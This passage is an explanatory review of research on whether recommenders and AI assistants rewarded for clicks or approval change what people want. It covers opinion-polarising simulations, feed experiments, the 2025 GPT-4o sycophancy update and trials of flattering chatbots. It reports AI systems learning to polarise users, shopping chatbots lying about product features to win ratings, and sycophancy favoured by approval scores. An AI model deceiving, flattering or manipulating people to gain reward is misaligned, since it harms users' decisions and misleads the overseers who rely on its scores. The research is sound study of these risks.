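Simulated users can also change when the system gains nothing by it. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a recommender that always shows users content matching their current opinion and never plans ahead. In the model, users who start slightly above the midpoint of the opinion scale drift to one extreme, and those who start slightly below it drift to the other. An experiment therefore needs a comparison to show that a system has learned to exploit such changes. The comparison could be the same news site with a different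 training method, or a centrist whom the system can't polarise.

With those comparisons, the experiments show that the political recommender learned to polarise users even though it was rewarded only for clicks. It found this strategy by trial and error, without being given any description of how users change, and it had to forgo clicks for about a quarter of each session before polarisation brought in more. Whether a real system could do the same depends on how changeable people are and how clearly the effect shows up in its data, and no simulation can settle either question.

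Williams and colleagues need a weaker assumption about people. Their argument works if a small minority of users would approve of harmful replies and the chatbot can recognise those users. A service with hundreds of millions of users very likely has such a minority.

### Richer simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans asked for follow-up experiments with longer sessions, more complex users and more realistic effects. Nobody appears to have published such a direct replication by late 2026, though simulated users have become much more elaborate. In *PB-GRPO* (2026), for example, a language model plays characters with a personality, a way of speaking and a hidden preference, such as wanting patient listening instead of solutions. Another model scores how well the assistant satisfied that preference, and the assistant learns from the score. Because the preference is written into the character, the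 assistant can score higher by discovering it but has little scope to change it. This kind of simulation is useful for teaching an assistant to adapt to people, but it would be poorly suited to studying preference shifts.

Recommender developers also report gains from simulations without showing what caused them. *RecoMind* (2025) compared a recommender that plans over a whole session with one that looks a single step ahead, using 100,000 simulated sessions. The planner got 9.1% more long views and 4.8% more saved items. This could be because it ordered items better or because it changed what the simulated users wanted.

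Using language models as simulated users creates its own problems. According to *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026), simulated users described as very active start accepting items that don't match their stated tastes so they can keep browsing. An experimenter could easily mistake this for a preference shift. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users may agree with an assistant's mistakes, which teaches the assistant to win their approval instead of doing its task. Results can also depend on small choices in how the simulation is set up. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a recommender appeared to produce no more activity than a chronological feed when each simulated user could take at most 12 actions at a time. With a limit of 20, it produced clearly more (16.9 actions against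 15.6).

Studies that train a system on simulated users and then test it on real ones are therefore especially valuable. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small language models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for an audience of 20 simulated characters, and trained each model on the versions the audience preferred. They tracked five kinds of misleading, populist or harmful content in each model's output, and nine of the ten rates increased. Disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model and fell for the other.

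Real people then compared sales pitches from one of the models before and after training, and chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). What the model learned from simulated customers therefore carried over to real ones. But misrepresentation in its pitches had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so most of its advantage must have come from something other than deception. The study didn't test whether the messages changed anyone's tastes or opinions.

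Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, provide a stronger link between simulated and real users. They trained shopping chatbots on ratings from simulated customers who could not see the products' features. When customers gave their ratings straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the value of their purchases fell. The chatbots had learned to exaggerate, for example by telling a customer who needed an 8K television that a set had 8K resolution when it didn't.

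The team then recruited 200 people online and gave them similar shopping tasks. It assigned them either this chatbot or one trained on ratings that simulated customers gave after learning how their purchases had turned out. Purchase value in the table runs from −1 for a product that lacks the required feature to 1 for the cheapest suitable one, and buying nothing counts as 0.

| Result with real people | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on later ratings |
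| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase value (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The participants shopped for products they had been told to want and chose from a few fixed questions, so real customers might be harder to fool. Still, a company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen no meaningful difference between the two chatbots. The worse one succeeded by changing what people expected, not what they wanted. Ana's score rose when she expected less, because she was rating a life she already had. But these shoppers gave their first rating before they knew what they had bought, so making them expect more raised their ratings.

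## Do real recommender systems change what people want?

Simulated users change according to rules that researchers wrote, so testing Russell's claim about social media requires real people. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), a blog post, calls the claim bold and surprising and asks what supports it. That question is hard to answer because the claim combines several others that need different evidence. Suppose a man who used to watch mostly cooking videos now watches mostly politics.

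| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| His feed changed | A record of what the service showed him over time |
| The feed changed his behaviour | His clicks and viewing, compared with those of similar people who got a different feed |
| The feed changed his preferences or opinions | What he says or chooses outside the feed, again with a comparison group |
| The system was rewarded for changing him | How the company trained the system, and whether the change later raised its score |

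There is plenty of evidence about feeds and behaviour, much less about opinions, and almost none about rewards.

### What automated accounts can see

Researchers can study a feed without the company's help by using a program to run accounts. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 such accounts for up to 15 days. Most had an assigned topic (flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change or US politics) and took one side. Each account first searched for videos that suited it and watched at least 25, then scrolled through TikTok's recommendations for about an hour a day. A language model classified each video from its description and soundtrack. If the video matched the account's topic and side, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Most accounts did the same with cooking videos, a neutral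 topic, and skipped everything else.

When accounts started with an interest in both cooking and a divisive topic, TikTok came to show them almost only cooking videos. Other accounts started with only a divisive topic, with eight accounts for each topic. Over the whole period, the politics accounts received 5,117 videos on their topic, the flat-earth accounts 735, the vaccine accounts 126 and the climate accounts 6. Accounts that took one side in politics kept getting mostly videos from that side, with no drift in either direction. Four further accounts liked both sides equally, and TikTok sent them mainly videos opposed to right-wing politics, whose share rose from roughly 85% to 90% in nine days. Some earlier audits had found that TikTok favoured the right, and Pecher and colleagues think the news at the time may explain part of their own result.

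An automated account's tastes are fixed by its instructions, so any change in its feed must come from the platform or the supply of videos. Such accounts are useful for studying feeds but not for studying changes in people, because a program can't tire of recipes or be persuaded by political videos. The TikTok accounts were also new, all appeared to be in the United States, and reacted to videos far more emphatically than most people do.

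*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* describes a randomised experiment that compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking amplified angry posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the ranking picked, so their engagement was a poor guide to what they wanted.

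### Different clicks, same tastes

People also change what they click on for tactical reasons. CloudResearch's *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms* gives the example of a Spotify listener who skips a song she likes because she doesn't want dozens of similar ones. Her taste hasn't changed, but a researcher who saw only her skips might conclude that it had.

Facebook (2021) reported from its own research that its recommenders can amplify users' preferences for certain kinds of content, including problematic content. By "preferences" it meant patterns of behaviour. When Facebook reduced users' exposure to the problematic content, their overall engagement rose 2%, so they do not seem to have missed that content much.

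A recommender that gets more clicks may have learned more about its users, or it may have learned to exploit their weaknesses. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, propose a way to tell the difference. Before the recommender starts work, they show each user every item by itself and record how likely she is to click on it. The items with the highest probabilities are her favourites. They then let the recommender choose lists for her and calculate

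$$\text{favourite share} = \frac{\text{expected clicks on favourites}}{\text{expected clicks on everything shown}}.$$

If total clicks rise while this share falls, they call it manipulation. When a recommender serves the same user repeatedly, they also repeat the one-at-a-time test later and score how much her list of favourites has changed, from 0 (no change) to 1 (a completely different list).

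In one example, a traveller chooses between a fast, expensive option, which is her favourite, and a slow, cheap one. The third option on the list is either a decoy, which is both slower and more expensive than the slow option, or an ordinary compromise. People tend to like an option better when they see it beside a similar but worse one.

| Third option | Order | Average click probability per item | Favourite share |
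| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decoy | Favourite first | 0.256 | 50% |
| Decoy | Favourite last | 0.264 | 24% |
| Compromise | Favourite first | 0.266 | 45% |
| Compromise | Favourite last | 0.266 | 21% |

Moving the favourite to the bottom halves its share in both cases, partly because people look less at the bottom of a list. But the move increases clicks, by about 3%, only when the decoy is present, so a system rewarded for clicks has a reason to make it only in that case. The traveller's tastes stay the same throughout. If she saw each option alone, she would still be most likely to click on the fast one.

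An algorithm that considers the whole list at once learned to use the decoy when trained on data in which it was common. It got more clicks than an algorithm that scores each item separately, but a lower favourite share. All the travellers were simulated, and real people may not behave like this. Experiments in *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems* found that a decoy increased demand for the option it was meant to promote when everyone saw the same recommendations, but reduced that demand when recommendations were personalised.

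*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) objects that Zhu and colleagues count any significant change in preference as manipulation. By that standard, a service that introduces someone to jazz has manipulated her if she comes to love it. The method measures change better than it measures manipulation. A company could use it on real customers by occasionally asking a random sample about single items outside the feed.

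### Ratings that pull other ratings

The clearest experimental evidence that a recommender can alter people's own evaluations comes from the laboratory. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius and colleagues showed people a system's predictions of how they would rate a television programme or jokes, which the experimenters had manipulated, and then had them watch or read the material and rate it. People gave higher ratings after seeing a high prediction than after a low one, and the effect depended on how reliable they thought the system was. Psychologists call this anchoring, because people's answers stay close to a number they have just seen.

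Anchoring may change only how people use the rating scale. Someone who can't decide between three stars and four might follow the displayed rating and enjoy the programme exactly as much. But Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, found that displayed ratings also changed how much people would pay for a song, even when they had to listen to a sample before naming a price. This makes the rating-scale explanation less convincing. Both sets of experiments measured the effect shortly after people saw the rating, so they provide little evidence about lasting tastes.

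Anchoring can also make a recommender look more accurate than it is. If a viewer would have given a programme three stars, but the system shows her a prediction of four, she may give it three and a half. The system's error falls from 1 star to 0.5, although it has learned nothing about her. This is a small, real version of the incentive that Krueger and colleagues described. But in these experiments the false predictions were chosen by the experimenters, not learned by an algorithm.

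### Feeds and political opinions

Most field experiments on feeds measure political opinions, which are easier to ask about than wants but not quite the same. The largest took place around the 2020 US election, in cooperation with Meta. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, enrolled more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram and gave a random subset a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports the same result from two companion experiments, one that reduced content from like-minded sources and one that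 reduced reshared posts.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, made recommendations more one-sided instead of removing them. They built a YouTube-like site with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, participants watched an assigned video first and then chose what to watch next, up to five videos in all. After each video, the site recommended four more. For some participants, three of the four had the same viewpoint as the video they had just watched, and for others, two did.

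The one-sided recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Liberals who got them chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals who got balanced recommendations, and conservatives who got them chose liberal videos 12 points less often than conservatives who got balanced ones. On an opinion scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04, and nearly all the effects were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions, both in the third experiment, were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

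In the fourth experiment, participants couldn't choose their videos, and some watched a sequence that became steadily more extreme. This didn't detectably polarise them either. When the team collected YouTube's actual recommendations, they found no such escalation, and extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones. The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total, so small samples can't explain the results.

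*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) did find a change of opinion. In the summer of 2023, X let people choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to keep to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Some had to switch the algorithm on, others had to switch it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had. The table compares those who switched with those who didn't.

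| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every effect of switching the algorithm on is statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off is. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change. Neither did reported well-being, so a system scored on life satisfaction would have gained nothing from this shift.

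Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry mainly by whom people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by political activists, and users who had just switched it on began to follow conservative activists. This also changed their chronological feeds, where the share of posts from conservative accounts became 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows the accounts it introduced, so turning it off removes only part of its influence. This could explain why the experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no effect.

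The asymmetry might also reflect differences between the two groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than those who had kept the default. The asymmetry remained when the team adjusted for such differences, but others, such as a stronger wish to control what one sees, could still explain it. Only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed, too few to say reliably who was affected, though the effect seems to come from Republicans and independents. Following an activist also doesn't necessarily mean that a user's wants changed. Some of these users may have acquired a taste for political argument, while others may have found someone who said what they already liked to hear.

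Selecting posts for their tone can also affect how people feel about the other party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X. Moving hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down changed people's feelings about the other party. X's own algorithm had no such effect in the other experiment, so evidence that a feed can change these feelings doesn't show that a particular feed does.

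### Was the exposure long enough?

Participants in the YouTube experiments watched for 23 minutes on average, which is long for a study of persuasion. When Liu and colleagues reviewed ten years of comparable experiments in one leading journal, the median exposure was 101 seconds. Their own experiments could also detect changes of opinion, because moderates who started with a conservative video ended up with different views from those who started with a liberal one. The results are therefore good evidence that a single evening of slanted recommendations does not radicalise most people. They provide very little evidence about habits that form over a year, and Liu and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

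The three-month test of a chronological Facebook feed was much longer, but it addressed a different question: what happens when people who have used an algorithm for years stop using it. If the algorithm changed them in their first few months and the change lasted, the experiment would find no effect, however large the change was. Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether, which also removes the accounts they follow, have found more of an effect. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation.

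Philine Widmer, one of the team, acknowledged in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* that the effect on X was small, but she pointed out that it took only seven weeks and that people have used such feeds for years. Multiplying the seven-week effect over years of use would be a mistake. At 0.12 standard deviations every seven weeks, users would move by about 0.9 in a year. If the algorithm were still moving its long-standing users at that rate, those who stayed on it should have ended the experiment clearly more conservative than those who left it. The difference was 0.02 and not significant. Either most of the effect comes early, or the accounts that people follow sustain it after they leave the algorithm.

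Short studies can even get the direction of a change wrong. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated shoppers and music listeners and found that relying more on recommendations seemed to broaden what they consumed, although each individual's range narrowed over time. The best test with real people would assign new users to different feeds when they join and follow them for several years. No such experiment appears to have been published.

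### Was the system rewarded for the change?

Even a large, lasting change in users' opinions would not show that the change helped the system meet its target. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, so a ranking that favours popular posts could have moved people to the right simply because conservative activists were popular on X in 2023. The owner's preferences may also have contributed to the shift. Both explanations are possible even if users' new opinions did not help the system meet its target.

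According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), most social platforms rank posts mainly by a weighted average of predicted responses:

$$\text{score} = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_n p_n,$$

where each $p$ is the predicted probability of a response, such as a like or a reply, and the company sets each weight $w$. If every response in the formula is immediate, the system is myopic and can change users' tastes only as a side effect. Adding a prediction of whether a user will return next month lengthens its horizon, and posts that form a habit then score higher.

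Some companies have gone further and used reinforcement learning to pursue long-term engagement directly. In live experiments on YouTube, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) tested SlateQ, which values a recommendation by its effect on the user's later engagement as well as their immediate response. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Kuaishou that is rewarded when users come back to the app sooner. The company had fully deployed it, and retention improved. So at least one very large service has trained its recommender on a target that could reward changing users. But people also come back sooner to an app that shows them better videos, and the published results don't show how much of the improvement came from better videos and how much from changes in users.

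*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) tests the theory that Amazon profits from making readers' tastes harder to change, using twenty years of public book ratings and a measure of how much effort a reader needs to leave a category. Among readers who did change categories, the measure rose over time. The paper doesn't present this as conclusive evidence, because ratings are only a small and biased part of what Amazon's system learns from, and the trend could have other causes.

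Outsiders have to study recommender systems mostly through documents. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* relies on academic papers, the companies' minimal documentation and files leaked by the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. These documents can show what a company rewards its system for, but not which recommendations earned the reward by changing the user.

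A platform could run an experiment to test whether its recommender changes what people want. It would randomly assign new users to two versions, one trained only on immediate responses and the other also on responses over the following months. Suppose that after a year the second group clicks 10% more. The company would then give both groups the same feed for a few weeks, one that ignores the accounts they had come to follow. If the difference disappeared, the second version had only been choosing content better. If it persisted, the users had changed, and surveys outside the app could help show whether they wanted different things or had just formed a stronger habit.

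To show that the system was rewarded for the change, the company would also need its training records. If a real system had learned the same strategy as the simulated recommender built by Kasirzadeh and Evans, its logs would show recommendations with poor immediate results, a high estimated long-term value, and a measurable effect on what people wanted afterwards. Only the platforms have those logs, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that a company that found proof of manipulation would have little incentive to publish it.

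## How do AI assistants change the people who approve of them?

Outside researchers can study assistants more directly than feeds such as TikTok's, which they can't retrain. They can tell a chatbot to flatter people, or alter a freely available model to behave more like a friend, and then randomly assign people to different versions. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026. Most also asked people to rate the assistant, so their trials show how each version influenced people and whether a score based on approval would have favoured it. Evidence about real training comes mainly from the companies that make the assistants.

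### The update that testers liked

Assistants usually learn from approval through a "preference model", which predicts how people would judge a reply and supplies the reward, as Meta's model of hearts did. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?* that most of the data used to train such models capture people's short-term preferences.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

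The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward, changed the assistant's memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the reward from users' clicks probably made matters worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

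A small shift in weights can cause such a change. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on users' clicks, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If clicks have weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1 - w$, the candid reply earns $8 - 3w$ and the flattering one earns $6 + 3w$. At $w = 0.3$ the candid reply scores higher, 7.1 to 6.9, and at $w = 0.4$ the flattering one does, 7.2 to 6.8. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights.

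OpenAI also relied on approval when it decided to release the update. Its automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and followed the users' reactions. It has since promised to block a release over concerns of this kind even when users like the new version.

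The episode is good evidence that rewarding approval can make an assistant more sycophantic. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its own assessment as preliminary. It also doesn't show that the update changed what anyone wanted, since people who had always enjoyed praise would have clicked thumbs-up too.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists use "liking" for the pleasure someone gets from an experience and "wanting" for the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a gambler or drug user may keep wanting something they like less and less. The distinction matters for subjective targets because a satisfaction rating mostly measures liking, while return visits mostly measure wanting.

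Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether an assistant could make the two diverge in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, each talk to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team made five versions of one model by adjusting its internal calculations. The warmest joked, confided in users and claimed to have feelings, while the coldest was formal and distant. The table compares the warmer, "relationship-seeking" versions with the colder, "relationship-avoiding" ones, treating each measure as if it were the target.

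| Possible target | Lead of the warmer versions |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging, after the first conversation | 11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging, after the twentieth conversation | 4 points out of 100 |
| How helpful, over the whole month | No clear difference |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 6 points out of 100 |
| Emotional and social health after four weeks | No clear difference |

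People got used to the warmer versions and gradually found the colder ones more engaging, but they became more attached to the warmer ones. Separation distress, measured by asking how sad people felt when conversations ended, was about 6 points higher with the warmer versions and rose faster over the month. In a parallel study, 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered the question about future companionship a month later. The warmer versions made no clear difference to their answers, so the effect seems to depend on repeated use.

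An operator who collected ratings after a single conversation, as companies often do in training, would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm assistant later. Collecting ratings after a month would reduce that error. But if the operator measured long-term success by return visits, they might reward users' attachment to the assistant instead of their enjoyment of it.

The trial couldn't test this directly, because participants had agreed to a conversation every weekday, so their visits are weak evidence of what they wanted. The team relied on what people reported and on one behavioural test, in which participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their assistant, and 44% did. The rate was highest for moderately warm versions, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest one, so there was no clear difference between warm and cold versions on average. Much of the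 rise in separation distress came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access, and some sadness at that point needn't be a sign of dependence.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted individuals by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. About 23% came to want the assistant more while liking it less. Some people would show this pattern by chance because ratings fluctuate, so the comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern. When the assistant was warm and the conversations were about personal matters, the estimate was one more for every 11.

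On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being, users of the warmer and colder versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05, so any effect of warmth was probably very small. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm assistant, but this benefit shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the personal conversations failed to help rather than caused harm, although the team did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

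People who used the warmer versions also rated their assistant 14 points closer to a friend than a tool, and became somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems in general are conscious. A single conversation had no clear effect on that belief.

Engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the peak.

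### Expectations of other people

An assistant can also change what people expect from their friends. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Everyone with an assistant had twelve conversations with it over three weeks, on topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

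People who used the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one. They spent no less time with others and did not feel significantly less understood by them. But they had come to feel almost as well understood by the assistant, rating it only 0.13 points below other people on this measure, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to friends and family.

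Ibrahim and colleagues think that being understood without effort raised the standard by which people judged their friends. An experiment with 592 other people supports this. After one conversation with a sycophantic assistant, participants expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough. The team also tested a rival explanation, that flattered users think worse of the people they have quarrelled with, and found no sign of this after one conversation.

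The fall in satisfaction is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the team had preregistered it only as an exploratory measure. As with other satisfaction scores, part of the fall could come from people rating their friends' company more strictly instead of enjoying it less. If the team's explanation is right, though, these people reported less satisfaction because they expected more from their friends, the reverse of Ana, who reported more because she expected less from her job.

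A system scored on people's satisfaction with their social lives would have lost points by flattering them. But the makers of assistants mostly collect ratings of the assistant, and flattery raised these ratings. People found the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after using it. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

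### Being told you are right

Flattery can also affect how people judge their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models approve of what users do. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

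The team then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got approval rated themselves about one point higher on a 7-point scale of how right they had been. Their willingness to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour was about half a point, or 10%, lower. In two experiments with 1,605 people who imagined themselves in someone else's conflict, this willingness was 28% and 21% lower. When these participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had read approving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read disapproving ones.

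People in the live chats still rated the approving assistant's replies 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many participants described sycophantic assistants as objective or honest. A company that trained its assistant on these ratings would therefore reward the version that made people less willing to make peace.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral assistant or group that thought about the conflict alone. Part of the difference may come from critical replies that made people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. In the live chats, the team heard only one side of each quarrel, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured intentions immediately after a single conversation, not what people went on to do.

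Operators also can't assume that an assistant influences people less because they approve of it less. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, repeated the live chats with 2,610 people and a sycophantic assistant, and warned some of them that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered their trust in the assistant and their wish to use it again, but did not reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

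*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) includes the comparison with no assistant, and its results are more reassuring. The researchers gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to invest some money, or what tax somebody owed. Participants said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or spent about three minutes discussing the decision beforehand, with either an ordinary chatbot or one told to be more supportive.

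The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of its arguments favoured what the person was already inclined to do. Yet it brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected it to move the two groups further apart. With the more supportive chatbot, 77% of the arguments favoured the person's leaning, and the groups ended about as far apart as they did with no chatbot.

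More sycophancy therefore did influence people, by removing the moderating effect of ordinary advice. But even biased advice contained facts and counterarguments that people had not considered, and the ordinary chatbot made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to take their side and allow for it. People may find this harder in a quarrel with a friend than in a decision about $3, though Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between their moral tasks and the others.

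### How much flattery people want

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not prefer a more supportive chatbot to the ordinary one. This matters because training a system on people's approval would keep making it more flattering if people always preferred more flattery. Participants found the supportive chatbot very slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, although that last difference is only borderline significant. The comparison covers about 10,000 conversations, so any sizeable preference for extra flattery would probably have shown up.

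Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, added a version that was less sycophantic than usual. They compared four versions of one model, three with special instructions and one without, and tested how often each still answered factual questions correctly after a user repeatedly pressed it to accept a wrong answer. They also had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of the versions, and 198 others use one for feedback on emails they had written.

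| Version | Correct answers under pressure | How users rated it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective | 81.9% | Less respectful and satisfying than the others |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | No clear difference from the sycophantic versions |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No clear difference from the ordinary version |

The fourth version, mildly sycophantic, also got about the same ratings as the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain had told the objective version to remain respectful, so its low rating for respect suggests that people found disagreement itself disrespectful. The version had no clear effect on how often people changed their opinions or on the quality of the finished emails. But each study had only about 50 people per version, so moderate differences could easily have gone unnoticed.

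These results are consistent with each other if approval rises with agreeableness up to roughly the level of today's assistants and then levels off or falls. In the choice between three styles, the neutral assistant that lost to the sycophantic one was less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot, because a second model had removed validating language from its replies. There was a similar curve for warmth in the four-week trial. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that existing models may be close to the level of validation that users like best. All of the 102 other models they tested favoured the user's leaning, but newer models had not become more sycophantic since 2024.

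So an approval score probably discourages an assistant from becoming much more candid than it is now, but may give it little reason to become much more flattering. The April 2025 update seems to be an exception, since testers liked it, but they may have liked it for its other changes. None of these experiments tested whether people who get used to a flattering assistant later want more flattery, which would raise the level that earns the most approval.

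### Approval in real conversations

The randomised trials show that assistants can influence people. Participants' ratings show which versions a company would favour if it trained on approval, but none of the teams trained an assistant on those ratings. OpenAI's account and a large study of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, are closer to real training, though neither followed individual users over time.

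In the Claude study, Sharma and colleagues used other AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by their "disempowerment potential". A conversation had this potential if it could leave the user with false beliefs, or if the user was handing over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the assistant. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might severely distort the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

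A conversation with the potential for harm may not cause any, because someone may ask an assistant what to do and then ignore the answer. The team found signs that the user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote for them, and regretted it at once. The true rates may be higher, because people who regret something don't always come back to say so.

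To see what users approved of, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up compared with the average |
| --- | --- |
| Moderate or severe potential, of all three kinds | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs of a moral judgement that was not the user's own | Much lower |
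| Signs of an action against the user's values | Much lower |

The ratings in the last two rows are low partly because the team often recognised these cases by the user's expressions of regret. They still show that harm can lower approval if the user notices it before she gives her rating. But someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy with Claude's encouragement may sincerely thank it. This is the closest case in the data to Bob, who approved of conspiracy theories once he believed them.

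The comparison has an important weakness, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who want an assistant to confirm their suspicions may also rate generously. In the conversations that could distort beliefs, users commonly asked for validation, got it and built further claims on it. Some of them probably already held the belief, so their approval would reflect what they wanted beforehand, as it did for the small minority of simulated users who rewarded harmful advice from the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained.

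The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say why. It may have risen because of new models, because users had become more willing to confide in Claude, or because different people were giving ratings.

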